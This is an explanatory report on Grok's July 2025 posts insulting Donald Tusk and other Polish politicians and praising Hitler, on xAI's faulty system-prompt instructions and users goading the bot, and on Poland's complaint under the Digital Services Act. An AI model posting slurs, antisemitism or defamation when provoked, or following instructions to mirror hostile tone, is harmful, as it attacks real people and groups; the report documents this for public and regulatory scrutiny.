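# Poland's July 2025 complaint to the European Commission about xAI's Grok

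## What Grok posted in July 2025 and why

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that answers users in public on the social network X, posted obscene insults about Polish politicians, mainly Prime Minister Donald Tusk. It also praised Adolf Hitler in English that day. The next day, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would complain to the European Commission, according to the Polish Press Agency's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*.

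xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released Grok in November 2023. The company merged with X, which Musk already owned, in March 2025, and has since become part of SpaceX, his rocket company. To use Grok on X, a user writes a question under a post and tags @grok. The answer appears as an ordinary X post, often in fewer than 450 characters, as Czopek (2025) explained in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of these exchanges, dates the feature to 7 March 2025 and uses a sample of 452,045 Grok replies from the following twelve weeks. Anything offensive that Grok writes in these replies is therefore visible to everyone on X, whereas most chatbots answer one person in private.

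The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms. The strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which the European Commission designates from those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them, so the Commission enforces the strictest duties against it, while Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises the company as its national authority.

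### From Musk's announcement to the shutdown

Musk had been complaining about Grok for weeks. In June he accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes that answer as correct. On 4 July Musk announced on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

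xAI added several lines to its published instructions for Grok at 7:01 p.m. US Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. They included instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates the change to Monday, but Sunday is more likely to be right because The Verge gives the time to the minute.

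The insults came on Tuesday 8 July. By that afternoon in the United States, Grok had stopped giving public text answers and produced only images, and later it stopped producing those too. That evening, a statement on the @grok account said xAI was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". NPR found that xAI also removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the public instructions that day. xAI deleted dozens of posts, according to Polskie Radio's *Musk pulls hateful X posts after AI chatbot lauds Hitler* (2025). The deletions followed complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, according to a wire report in Malay Mail (2025).

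### The posts

Grok's most-viewed Polish post drew more than 880,000 views before it was removed. In it, Grok called Tusk "a fucking traitor" who had sold Poland to Germany and the EU, and ended with a sexual obscenity, according to a translation by Notes from Poland, an English-language news site. In another post, which had over 15,000 views, Grok accused Tusk of grovelling for years to the former German chancellor Angela Merkel and to Brussels, where he had been president of the European Council.

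Grok's accusations of treason echoed a regular claim by Law and Justice (PiS), the national-conservative party that leads the opposition, that Tusk serves German interests, as Notes from Poland pointed out. The subject was also sensitive that summer. On 1 June Rafał Trzaskowski, the candidate of Tusk's camp, had lost the presidential election to Karol Nawrocki, the PiS candidate. Tusk had supported recounts, as Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2025) reported. One of Grok's replies mocked Tusk as a sore loser who cried for a recount after losing the election, although he had not been a candidate.

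Grok also posted about Prime Minister Tusk's marriage. His wife, Małgorzata, had a relationship with another man in the 1980s, which she later discussed in a book. A user asked Grok to retell the story in the style of a gangster film. Grok set its reply in communist-era Gdynia, called Tusk a cuckold and used sexual slurs for his wife.

Grok also insulted Tusk's opponents. It described Mateusz Morawiecki, the PiS politician who was prime minister before Tusk, as a "smartass in a suit" who had got rich on EU funds along with his party. PAP and a TVP World report preserved as Lemkin Institute's *Poland may block X over Grok AI’s hate-filled posts, minister warns* (2025) both list posts about Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of PiS, and the late Polish pope John Paul II among the offensive ones. Polish headlines from the time, reproduced in the OECD's *Grok AI Update Causes Offensive and Harmful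 Outputs on X Platform* (2025), add Roman Giertych, a lawyer and member of parliament on Tusk's side, as well as Musk, X and Grok itself.

We would expect Grok to abuse people on all sides if it was picking up the hostility in each question. If xAI had simply tilted it towards PiS, its attacks on Morawiecki and Kaczyński would be hard to explain. But the same headlines also report that Grok praised Confederation, a far-right party, and the far-right politician Grzegorz Braun, which a general push to the right would explain better.

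The worst English-language posts were antisemitic. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a video game. It attacked an X account with the surname Steinberg for supposedly celebrating children's deaths in the Texas floods, and treated the Jewish-sounding name as part of the offence. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler, and in a further reply described camps as an effective method.

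Some accounts of that week also include Grok's remarks questioning whether the Nazis murdered six million Jews, but Czopek dates those to mid-May 2025. That month, Grok also kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed the South African remarks on an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions. It then began publishing the instructions, which is why The Verge could report the July change so quickly.

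### Two changes to the instructions

These standing instructions form a system prompt, which the operator gives a chatbot before it reads a user's message. The model generates its reply from both the prompt and the user's post. Lucas Hansen of the AI nonprofit CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a new line in the prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour quickly, because the operator doesn't have to change the trained model.

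When the scandal broke, reporters knew only about the lines of 6 July. xAI disclosed a second change late on Friday 11 July (12 July in Europe). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) covered the statement, and xAI's *Groks instructies* (2025) reposts it in full. According to the statement, the company updated code "upstream" of the @grok bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which was 8 a.m. on Tuesday in Warsaw, and mistakenly added a set of "deprecated", or retired, instructions. xAI switched off @grok at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, thirteen minutes past midnight in Warsaw. The old instructions were therefore live for some 16 hours, throughout the day in Poland when the insults appeared.

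The appended set had eleven lines. After experiments to find out which of them did the damage, xAI blamed three:

- Grok was to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It was to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It was to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

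Engadget and Willison (2025), a programmer who copied the passage to his blog on 12 July, quote the same three lines, so the wording is reliable.

Such lines could easily turn a goading question into abuse. Suppose a user writes, in coarse Polish, that Tusk has sold the country, and asks Grok to comment. The second line required the model to match the coarseness, the first removed a reason to hold back, and the third favoured a lively answer over a dull one. Another of the eleven lines required Grok to reply in the language of the post, so the abuse would be in Polish. Another required it to include any related news or backstory, which may be why a rant about treason mentioned the recount. xAI conceded that the instruction on tone led Grok to prioritise earlier posts in the thread, "including any unsavory posts", over answering responsibly or refusing. It added that the lines reinforced any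 leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech. Once Grok had posted an insult, the thread presumably contained more abuse for it to match when the next user asked a question.

This explanation convincingly accounts for the Polish posts, but not for everything Grok wrote that week, because some of the trouble began earlier. On 6 July, a day before the faulty code went live, *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) reported on Grok's remarks about Jews in the film industry. The public prompt lines of 6 July also had an effect. The New York Times put political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt, and after that change the chatbot attributed more of the violence since 2016 to the left, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Most likely, the 6 July lines shifted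 Grok's political answers and the retired lines caused the swearing and mimicry. xAI evidently did not blame the line about politically incorrect claims, since the company restored that line on 15 July.

Experts who commented before xAI's statement disagreed about how much a prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once led a research team at Twitter, thought a change in the model's training was a more probable cause than one line in a prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. xAI said in its statement that the fault was independent of the underlying model, which contradicts Messing's view, but it published no results from its experiments,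 and outsiders cannot check the claim.

Messing's second point holds whichever of them is right. A developer who wants to keep a chatbot from producing hate speech would train it accordingly, or at least filter its output, rather than rely on a prompt. xAI's announcement on 8 July that it had now acted to stop hate speech before Grok posts suggests that no effective filter had been in place.

### The part that users played

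Musk offered a simpler explanation on 9 July, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". There is good evidence that it was too compliant. PAP, Brussels Signal and TVP World all describe the Polish posts as replies to users, and the gangster-film post answered a request that invited crude language. The best evidence comes from Polskie Radio, which reported that Grok abused Tusk as a traitor in response to provocative questions, but answered a neutral one by saying that his treason was a "right-wing media narrative" and that there was hypocrisy on both sides. Among English-language posts, NPR found neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

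Grok's own explanation, which it gave to Marcel Kiełtyka of the Polish fact-checking association Demagog, was that Musk's update had made it "more 'based' and right-wing". "Based" is internet slang for being bold and unbothered by others' opinions, and one of the eleven retired lines described Grok as "maximally based". The chatbot was probably echoing its instructions. The remark is weak evidence about anything else, because a language model cannot reliably report what its developers changed.

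Engadget reported that Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting, so provocation does not explain every post. Press reports omit the user's question for most of the Polish posts, including the one with 880,000 views, so readers cannot tell how much of the abuse was already in the question.

A user's attempt to provoke Grok does not settle who is responsible for the reply. The user who wanted a gangster film chose the style and the story, but the slurs against Małgorzata Tusk came from Grok. xAI itself says that under its normal instructions the chatbot should have answered such requests responsibly or refused them, which puts the fault in xAI's code. The company could also expect users to provoke Grok. In 2016 Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release, and xAI says that it tests Grok's prompt against the range of personas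 found on X. Only xAI could switch off the @grok account. The company says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, Pacific time, and it left the account running until after three in the afternoon.

### Turkey's court order

Turkey reacted faster than anyone in the EU. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) identifies the court as the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace. The authorities objected to insults against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Turkish media said that Grok posted these, too, in answer to certain questions from users. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) cites an estimate of about 50 posts from Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul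 Bilgi University.

The order was narrower than some headlines implied. Grok as a whole stayed available, though the transport and infrastructure minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said Turkey would impose a total ban if necessary. The order was based on Turkish criminal law, which punishes such insults with up to four years in prison and which critics say the government often uses to stifle dissent. Gawkowski instead complained to the Commission under a law on the duties of platforms. On 11 September, a Turkish group that tracks internet bans reported a second court order, this time against the entire @grok account. According to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*, users in Turkey could still open the account then.

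## Poland's complaint and what Poland could do itself

Gawkowski gave the government's response in an interview with the private radio station RMF FM on Wednesday 9 July, the day after the insults. He was a deputy prime minister and the digital affairs minister, and belonged to the Left, one of the parties in Tusk's coalition. He said Grok's posts showed "a higher level of hate speech, driven by algorithms", as translated in Polskie Radio's *Poland to seek EU action against Musk over AI chatbot* (2025). He argued that ignoring them would be a mistake that might harm people later, and complained that some politicians had made fun of the matter.

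Gawkowski said in an interview that his ministry would report the posts to the European Commission, which could investigate and, "if necessary, impose a fine on X". He added that freedom of speech belongs to people, not to artificial intelligence. *Poland wants the EU to fine Elon Musk's xAI after obscene comments*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, has the fullest English account of the interview.

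He also discussed switching off X. He first said that existing rules in Europe and Poland might not be enough, and that the state needed the authority to close large platforms that ignored reports of violations. But he then said that Poland already had the means to close X, naming the Electronic Communications Act. Under that act, he said, the telecoms regulator, the Office of Electronic Communications (UKE), could issue such decisions, though UNN quotes no particular provision. He said the government could also consider new rules, but added, "No one is planning this today, just to be clear."

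Much of the coverage left out that last remark. PAP reported a warning that Warsaw could ban X, and Brussels Signal quoted Gawkowski as saying "I do not exclude such an outcome". Taken together, his remarks threatened a ban without committing Poland to one. Poland did not ban X, and Gawkowski was still posting there in January 2026.

### The letter to the Commission

Gawkowski wrote the same day to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. The news site Euractiv published the letter, according to heise's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok*. In it he complained of "erratic replies full of swear words", many of which he considered defamatory. *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe* (Tar, 2025) reported that he also raised systemic risks to fundamental rights. The DSA uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harms,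 such as the spread of illegal content, that the biggest platforms must assess and reduce.

In his boldest claim, Gawkowski wrote that there was good reason to believe the harmful effects were deliberate rather than accidental, according to Stieffatre in *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. He cited as evidence the instruction that Grok should not hesitate to make politically incorrect statements.

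Three days later xAI instead blamed the retired instructions that it had revived by mistake. If xAI is right, Gawkowski had blamed the wrong line. His claim still had some basis. Someone at xAI had once deliberately written the retired instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people, and the company restored the line he objected to within a week of his letter. But nobody has produced evidence that xAI wanted Grok to insult Tusk or praise Hitler, which is the most natural reading of "by design".

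Stieffatre quotes Poland as asking the Commission "to open an investigation into an alleged breach of the DSA". Gawkowski also asked the Commission to take "all necessary measures" to prevent further abuses of EU citizens' fundamental rights.

The ministry described the requests more precisely on 7 September, in reply to written questions about the supervision of AI that ten members of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, had sent on 21 July (interpellation 10943). Dariusz Standerski (2025), a secretary of state at the ministry, said the letter had pointed to a possible breach of the DSA by X and to the need to extend the existing case against X to cover Grok. The ministry had also asked for an update on that case, which he described as dragging on.

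The requests to open an investigation and to extend an existing one are compatible, since the Commission could investigate Grok within a case it already had open. The request for news was a mild reproach. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and in July 2024 it issued preliminary findings, provisionally concluding that X had broken the rules on deceptive design and advertising transparency. A year later it had still not reached a decision. Gawkowski was already impatient before the Grok affair. In January 2025 he told European journalists in Warsaw that the problem was "having the courage to apply the DSA rules", according to Agence Europe's *Krzysztof Gawkowski believes European Commission must “firmly” apply ‘DSA’ regulation*.

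Gawkowski raised the possibility of a fine on the radio, but he wanted the Commission to investigate first. Neither Stieffatre's quotations nor Standerski's summary mentions a fine.

Many reports also named the wrong company. The ministry's complaint was about X's duties under the DSA as a very large online platform, but UNN's headline said Poland was asking the EU to fine xAI, and The European Conservative's *Poland to Report X Chatbot to EU Over Antisemitism and Insults* said Poland planned to report xAI. Polskie Radio opened its article with EU action against xAI but later mentioned a possible fine against X. The mix-up is understandable because X and xAI were by then one business.

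The members of the Sejm had asked whether the ministry would hold xAI responsible as Grok's operator, and whether AI models should have a representative in each country to whom individuals could address claims. Standerski answered the first question by describing the complaint about X and did not answer the second. The complaint to the Commission therefore offered nothing to a person defamed by Grok who wanted redress from xAI.

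### The charge of censorship

Gawkowski's critics thought he was using a chatbot's malfunction as an excuse to threaten a platform where people criticise the government. A Russian-language blog reposted one article taking this view as *Они хотят цензуры* ("They want censorship", 2025). The article drew on the Polish outlet wPolityce and stressed that Gawkowski was considering shutting down the whole service.

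The critics had some grounds. A minister in Tusk's government was talking about closing X a day after Grok had posted abuse about Tusk there, using terms that Notes from Poland traced to the opposition's attacks on him. By the time of the interview, xAI had already stopped Grok's public replies and begun deleting posts.

Gawkowski answered that only people have freedom of speech. That is a reasonable defence of action against Grok, since Poles can still criticise Tusk if a company has to stop its chatbot from swearing at him, but a poor defence of blocking X, which would also cut off the people who post there. A better defence is that he wrote to a regulator outside Poland and, in the requests that Stieffatre and Standerski describe, did not ask for X to go offline. The antisemitic posts also gave Poland a reason to complain that was unrelated to Tusk's reputation.

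### A regulator without a law

Poland complained to the Commission partly because it could do little itself. The DSA has applied throughout the EU since February 2024, but each member state must name a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises it, and pass a law giving that authority its powers. In July 2025 Poland had not passed such a law, although the ministry had been working on one since 2024.

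Even a fully equipped coordinator would have had a limited role. Gramatyka (2026), another secretary of state at the ministry, explained to the Sejm that only the Commission enforces the duties specific to the largest platforms. For other matters, the coordinator in the country where a company is established or has its legal representative takes the lead. Gramatyka gave the example of the streaming site Kick, which has its representative in Malta. Once Poland had fully implemented the DSA, the president of UKE would pass Polish complaints about Kick to the Maltese regulator. Complaints about X would likewise go to Ireland.

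The Sejm passed the implementing law on 21 November 2025, as an amendment to the Act on Providing Services by Electronic Means. It made the president of UKE the main supervisor. The National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT) would supervise video-sharing platforms, and the consumer protection office would supervise online marketplaces.

The disputed part was a procedure, specific to Poland, for ordering platforms to block illegal content. Polskie Radio's *Polish digital minister urges swift signature of online content law* (2026) and Gramatyka describe how it would have worked:

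- Police, prosecutors, tax and customs officials, copyright holders or an ordinary user could ask UKE to block an item, or KRRiT if it was on a video-sharing platform.
- The item had to fall under one of 27 offences, most of them in the Criminal Code. They included threats, incitement to suicide, the promotion of totalitarian ideologies, and incitement to hatred or insults on national, ethnic, racial or religious grounds.
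- The platform would inform the author, who had two days to respond.
- The regulator would decide within two days if the police or a prosecutor had asked, within seven days for other applicants, and within 21 days in especially complicated cases.
- The author could challenge the decision in court within 14 days.

This law would have made little difference to the posts of 8 July. Grok's praise of Hitler and its attack on a user with a Jewish-sounding name could plausibly have fallen under the offences of promoting Nazism and insulting people because of their ethnicity. The obscenities about Tusk fit less well, because neither Gramatyka nor Polskie Radio lists ordinary defamation or insults to politicians among the offences. The procedure would also have been too slow, because xAI switched Grok off within about 16 hours of the faulty update, and a Polish regulator would have had two days to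 decide even when the police made the request.

### Gawkowski's appeal and two vetoes

The law suited Grok's next scandal much better. Around the New Year, Polish media reported that users were getting Grok to make sexually explicit images of real people, including minors, without their consent. The 27 offences included child pornography and distributing a naked image of someone without permission. Gawkowski wrote on X that there should be "no consent" for AI systems to generate illegal content that harms people, and accused Grok of "testing how far it can go". He said Poland's legal tools were ready and needed only President Karol Nawrocki's signature.

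The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation in Warsaw, also put pressure on Nawrocki. On 5 January 2026 it asked his wife, Marta Nawrocka, to persuade him that the DSA would protect children, and 132 experts supported the appeal. Panoptykon's position is notable because digital rights groups are often wary of giving officials the power to block content.

Nawrocki said in November that the bill "overregulated" EU rules and could limit Poles' ability to share opinions online. He vetoed it on 9 January, calling it "Orwellian", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content* (2026).

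The government then split the law in two so that the dispute over blocking would not delay the rest. The cabinet adopted both bills on 2 June and they reached the Sejm a week later, as Standerski (2026) told its members. Nawrocki signed the first bill in September. It made the president of UKE the coordinator and let Poland fine platforms that break the DSA, according to Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA* (2026). Winogrodzki's *Nawrocki podpisał pięć ustaw, jego rzecznik zwrócił uwagę na jedną* (2026) reported that the president's spokesman, Rafał Leśkiewicz, called the result a triumph of the veto. The law took effect on 6 November 2026, sixteen months after Grok's posts.

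The second bill contained the blocking procedure. Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent podpisał sześć ustaw, jedną zawetował* (2026) recorded that the Sejm finished work on it on 22 October and Nawrocki vetoed it on 13 November. The bill would have let UKE and KRRiT order the blocking of content containing violence or threats based on race, religion or political affiliation, among other grounds. At the request of the police or a prosecutor, they could have immediately blocked content that encouraged suicide or involved accepting a contract to kill. The bill would also have let officials order platforms to restore content they had wrongly removed.

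Nawrocki's main objection was that officials could add a whole domain to a register of blocked sites. He argued that a single illegal comment could then take an entire news site offline, which would break the constitutional rule that restrictions on rights must be proportionate. Petryszyn (2026), in *Prezydenckie weto i obawy o cenzurę. Nowe zasady blokowania treści wstrzymane*, quotes him as saying that the mere possibility of blocking a platform would give the authorities a powerful means of pressing it to moderate posts as they wished. Nawrocki also argued that existing Polish and EU law already allowed the state to fight the crimes in question. According to InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026), he acknowledged that the government had separated the EU rules from the blocking powers as he wanted, but complained that it had widened officials' powers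 late in the process.

Gawkowski replied that the veto would hurt citizens and benefit big platforms and people who use the internet to break the law. He said Nawrocki was personally responsible for the consequences.

The example of the single comment is extreme, and Warsaw Business Journal's *President vetoes law blocking illegal content on the internet* (2026) notes that users would have had a right of appeal. The worry about political pressure is harder to dismiss, partly because in July 2025 Gawkowski had asked for the authority to close large platforms while his own government was the target of the abuse. Such a power could affect how X treats posts about the government even if a regulator never blocked X.

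The veto left Poland with a coordinator but no fast blocking procedure. Poland has still not fully implemented the DSA, and Warsaw Business Journal warns of possible legal and financial consequences.

### The TikTok letter

While the first bill was waiting for Nawrocki's decision, the ministry wrote to Virkkunen again. A TikTok profile had become popular by posting AI-generated videos of young women in the national colours calling for Poland to leave the EU. Poland considered the videos almost certainly Russian disinformation, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Standerski (2025) wrote on 29 December, in *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform*, that the videos looked like a coordinated campaign and threatened public order and the democratic process.

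He asked the Commission to open proceedings over TikTok's handling of systemic risks and its content moderation, and to require a detailed report from TikTok on how far the material had spread and what the company had done about it. He also asked it to consider interim measures, meaning temporary restrictions during an investigation, to limit the spread of the videos, and to coordinate with UKE and tell the Polish authorities the outcome. Standerski sent a copy to UKE's president, Przemysław Kuna, and called him Poland's Digital Services Coordinator, although the law appointing the coordinator did not take effect until ten months later.

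Standerski thus specified steps that the July complaint's phrase "all necessary measures" had left open. His complaint about TikTok was also more conventional. He accused the platform of failing to moderate and label videos that someone else had uploaded, whereas the posts in the Grok case came from an account run by X's parent company. The profile had disappeared from TikTok by the time the request became public on 30 December.

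Poland has continued to ask the Commission to act against online platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok on X over the sexualised images. Gawkowski said it had done so at Poland's request, PAP reported. In late August the government asked the Commission to fine Meta €250 million for failing to deal properly with fraudulent adverts, the first time it had named a sum in these complaints.

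## How the Digital Services Act applies to a chatbot's posts

Poland complained about X rather than xAI because the DSA covers "intermediary services", which transmit or store what other people write. A social network fits that description, but a chatbot that writes its own answers does not obviously fit it. As of January 2026, the Commission had designated X, but not Grok, as a very large online platform (Yaşar, 2026, *Digital Services Act as AI governance*). X therefore has the duties, and they extend to Grok only because X has built Grok into its network. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) omits this distinction and describes both X and Grok as subject to the DSA.

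### Who counts as X

The DSA places its strictest duties on a platform's "provider" but does not define the word. X argued that it means only X Internet Unlimited Company, the Dublin subsidiary that runs the network in the EU. The Commission rejected this argument in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X over matters unrelated to Grok. It held that the provider was a single economic unit made up of the Dublin company, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Musk. It reasoned that a subsidiary that merely carries out its parent's decisions cannot ensure compliance alone. It cited Musk's posts announcing changes to X's verification badges as evidence of his control.

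X.AI Holdings Corp. is also the parent of the company that develops Grok, so the July 2025 headlines that named xAI were more accurate than they seemed. On the Commission's reading, however, xAI's parent is responsible as a provider of X, not as the maker of a chatbot. X maintains that its network and the AI business operate independently.

### Whether Grok belongs in X's risk assessment

Article 34 requires X to assess the systemic risks created by the design and operation of its service and any "related systems", which expressly include algorithms, and by how people use the service. The DSA does not define "related systems", but Yaşar thinks Grok may well be one. Users can open a private Grok chat in a tab on X, post its answers directly, or tag @grok for a public reply. When xAI bought X, Musk said the two companies would combine their "data, models, compute, distribution and talent".

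The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle examines the legal and technical links between X and Grok in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), an article summarising a forthcoming study. She finds that xAI offers Grok in three variants and concludes that each is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Yet none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their reports at will.

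There is a reasonable argument for reading the act more narrowly. Article 2 excludes any service that is not an intermediary service, even if people reach it through one. On this reading, Grok is a separate service that posts on X, as a newspaper might. Yaşar also notes that the drafters mainly had in mind recommender and advertising systems, which select and rank content, and material supplied by third parties. Content that a platform generates itself "does not sit comfortably" in such a law, she writes, and the EU has a separate AI Act for AI models.

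The narrower reading works best for Grok's own website and app. Yaşar lists these alongside the @grok account and the private chat on X, and if these are Vergnolle's three variants, her conclusion is bold for the standalone product. The narrower reading works badly for @grok, because requiring X to examine how @grok affects X regulates the social network, which Article 2 does not exclude. Even if Grok were an independent user of X, its posts would come under "the use made of" the service. The Commission took the broader view in January 2026, when it opened a case on "the deployment of Grok's functionalities into X" (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the point.

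### The duties, applied to July 2025

X has to assess its systemic risks at least once a year and before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. X has deployed Grok in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Grok's public replies, which began in March 2025, look like a clear case for an assessment before launch, because they let a language model post to everyone on X from its own account.

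The July change to Grok's instructions is a harder case. Editing a system prompt adds no new function, so X could argue that it needed no new risk assessment. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that platforms should assess risks whenever they significantly update an AI system. That is sensible policy, but it goes beyond the wording of Article 34. If xAI revived the retired instructions by mistake, as it says, nobody could have assessed that change in advance.

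Article 35 fits the accident better. It requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform has identified, and its examples include testing algorithmic systems and strengthening internal supervision. For Grok, such measures could include a check that stops old instructions from going live, test questions in the main European languages, and a filter on replies. A single mistake would not prove that X's measures were unreasonable, but X had good reason to expect trouble from changes to Grok's instructions. Less than two months earlier, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to them for the "white genocide" posts.

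Article 34 also weakens Musk's explanation that users had manipulated Grok. It requires X to consider how "intentional manipulation" of its service affects the risks, and to account for regional and linguistic factors, including those specific to one member state. X therefore had to consider the risk that people would goad a chatbot into abuse in Polish.

Under Article 42, X must send each risk assessment to the Commission and the Irish regulator, and publish it within three months of receiving the auditors' report for that year. X (2025) published its third report in August 2025, covering the year to 30 June. The posts about Tusk came eight days after that period ended, but the launch of public replies in March and the scandal in May both fell within it, so timing does not explain the omission that Vergnolle found. X also said in the report that all its products go through safety checks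 before deployment and that it assesses the most important ones throughout their lifetime. Either those checks did not cover Grok's instructions or they failed on 7 July.

### Illegal posts and badly managed risks

Whether a post is illegal depends on laws other than the DSA. The DSA counts content as illegal if it breaks EU law or any member state's law that is compatible with EU law. The same post can therefore be illegal in Poland and lawful elsewhere.

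The obscenities about Tusk are the least certain case. Insulting someone is a crime in Poland, usually prosecuted privately by the victim, and Germany has a heavier penalty for insulting politicians. But the European Court of Human Rights has held since the 1980s that politicians must tolerate harsher criticism than private citizens, and a court might treat "traitor" as crude political opinion. The sexual slurs against Małgorzata Tusk would be harder to defend because she holds no office.

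Defamation usually depends on an allegation that could damage someone's reputation. Grok's remark that Mateusz Morawiecki had got rich on EU funds fits this description better than its insults to Tusk, because a court can assess whether the remark is true. Gawkowski's letter called many of the replies defamatory, but several of the best-known ones were closer to plain abuse.

The antisemitic posts were the most likely to be illegal. A 2008 EU framework decision requires member states to punish public incitement to hatred or violence against ethnic and religious groups, and Holocaust denial that is likely to stir up such hatred. Polish law also punishes people who promote Nazism or deny Nazi crimes. Naming Hitler as the man to deal with people who have Jewish surnames is close to the central conduct these laws prohibit. Prosecutors would struggle to show who had the necessary intent when a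 model wrote the words. But the posts could still be illegal content under the DSA, which defines the term by the information itself rather than its author's guilt.

X can break its risk duties even if every post was lawful. Besides the spread of illegal content, Article 34 covers harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's well-being. The rights it names include human dignity and respect for private and family life. The gangster-film post about the Tusks' marriage concerns both, whether or not it was a crime in Poland. Replies that called the prime minister a traitor and a sore loser five weeks after a close presidential election could affect civic discourse.

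One illegal post does not prove a breach. Article 8 forbids any general obligation on platforms to monitor everything they store, and Article 35 requires reasonable measures, which will sometimes fail. MediaLaws, writing about Grok's later sexualised images, says the test is whether X could foresee the harm and had properly assessed and reduced the risk before deploying the tool widely. By that test, xAI's procedures and safeguards in July 2025 would matter more to the Commission than the exact legal status of each insult.

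### Can X claim to be only the host?

A lawsuit against X over one of Grok's posts would involve a different part of the DSA. Article 6 protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material that it stores at a user's request, provided the service does not know about the material or removes it quickly once it does. Without this exemption, a social network could be liable for every defamatory post on it.

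The exemption from liability may not cover Grok's replies, because no user wrote them. A recital, or explanatory paragraph, in the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) rules out the exemption when the information comes from the provider rather than a user, or when the provider plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. xAI wrote Grok's instructions, trained the model and ran the account.

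X has two possible answers. It could say that the user who tags @grok is the real author and the model only processes the request automatically. X took a similar position in January 2026, when it warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This argument is plausible where a user dictates the offensive words, but much less so where a user asks for a comment and Grok supplies the slur. Alternatively, X could argue that xAI is an ordinary user whose account it hosts. But Article 6 withdraws the exemption where the user acts "under the authority or the control of the provider", so this argument probably fails if a court accepts the Commission's view that X and xAI's parent form one economic unit.

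X has a stronger claim to the exemption when a user takes an answer from the private Grok chat and posts it under their own name. X then stores the text at that user's request, even though its sister company's model wrote it. X's claim is considerably weaker for the posts of 8 July, because they came from @grok itself.

X would not automatically be liable if it lost the exemption. Under the same preamble, national or other EU law determines when a provider is liable, so Tusk would still have to show that a post broke Polish law. Articles 34 and 35 would apply to X even if it kept the exemption, because they cover the platform's conduct regardless of who is liable for an individual post.

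### A minister's letter and a formal request

Only the Commission enforces Articles 34, 35 and 42. It can demand information before opening formal proceedings, inspect a company's premises, and order access to the company's databases and algorithms. It could use these powers to check xAI's account of which instructions caused the abuse.

Under Article 65 of the DSA, a national regulator acting as Digital Services Coordinator can formally ask the Commission to act if it suspects a breach. It sends a reasoned request through a shared information system, setting out the facts, the provisions concerned and its reasons for thinking the breach is systemic. Ministers have no such right, so Gawkowski's letter was a political request that the DSA did not oblige the Commission to answer. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because a letter may be enough to prompt the Commission to act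 on its own initiative, and Article 65 sets no deadline for answering even a proper request.

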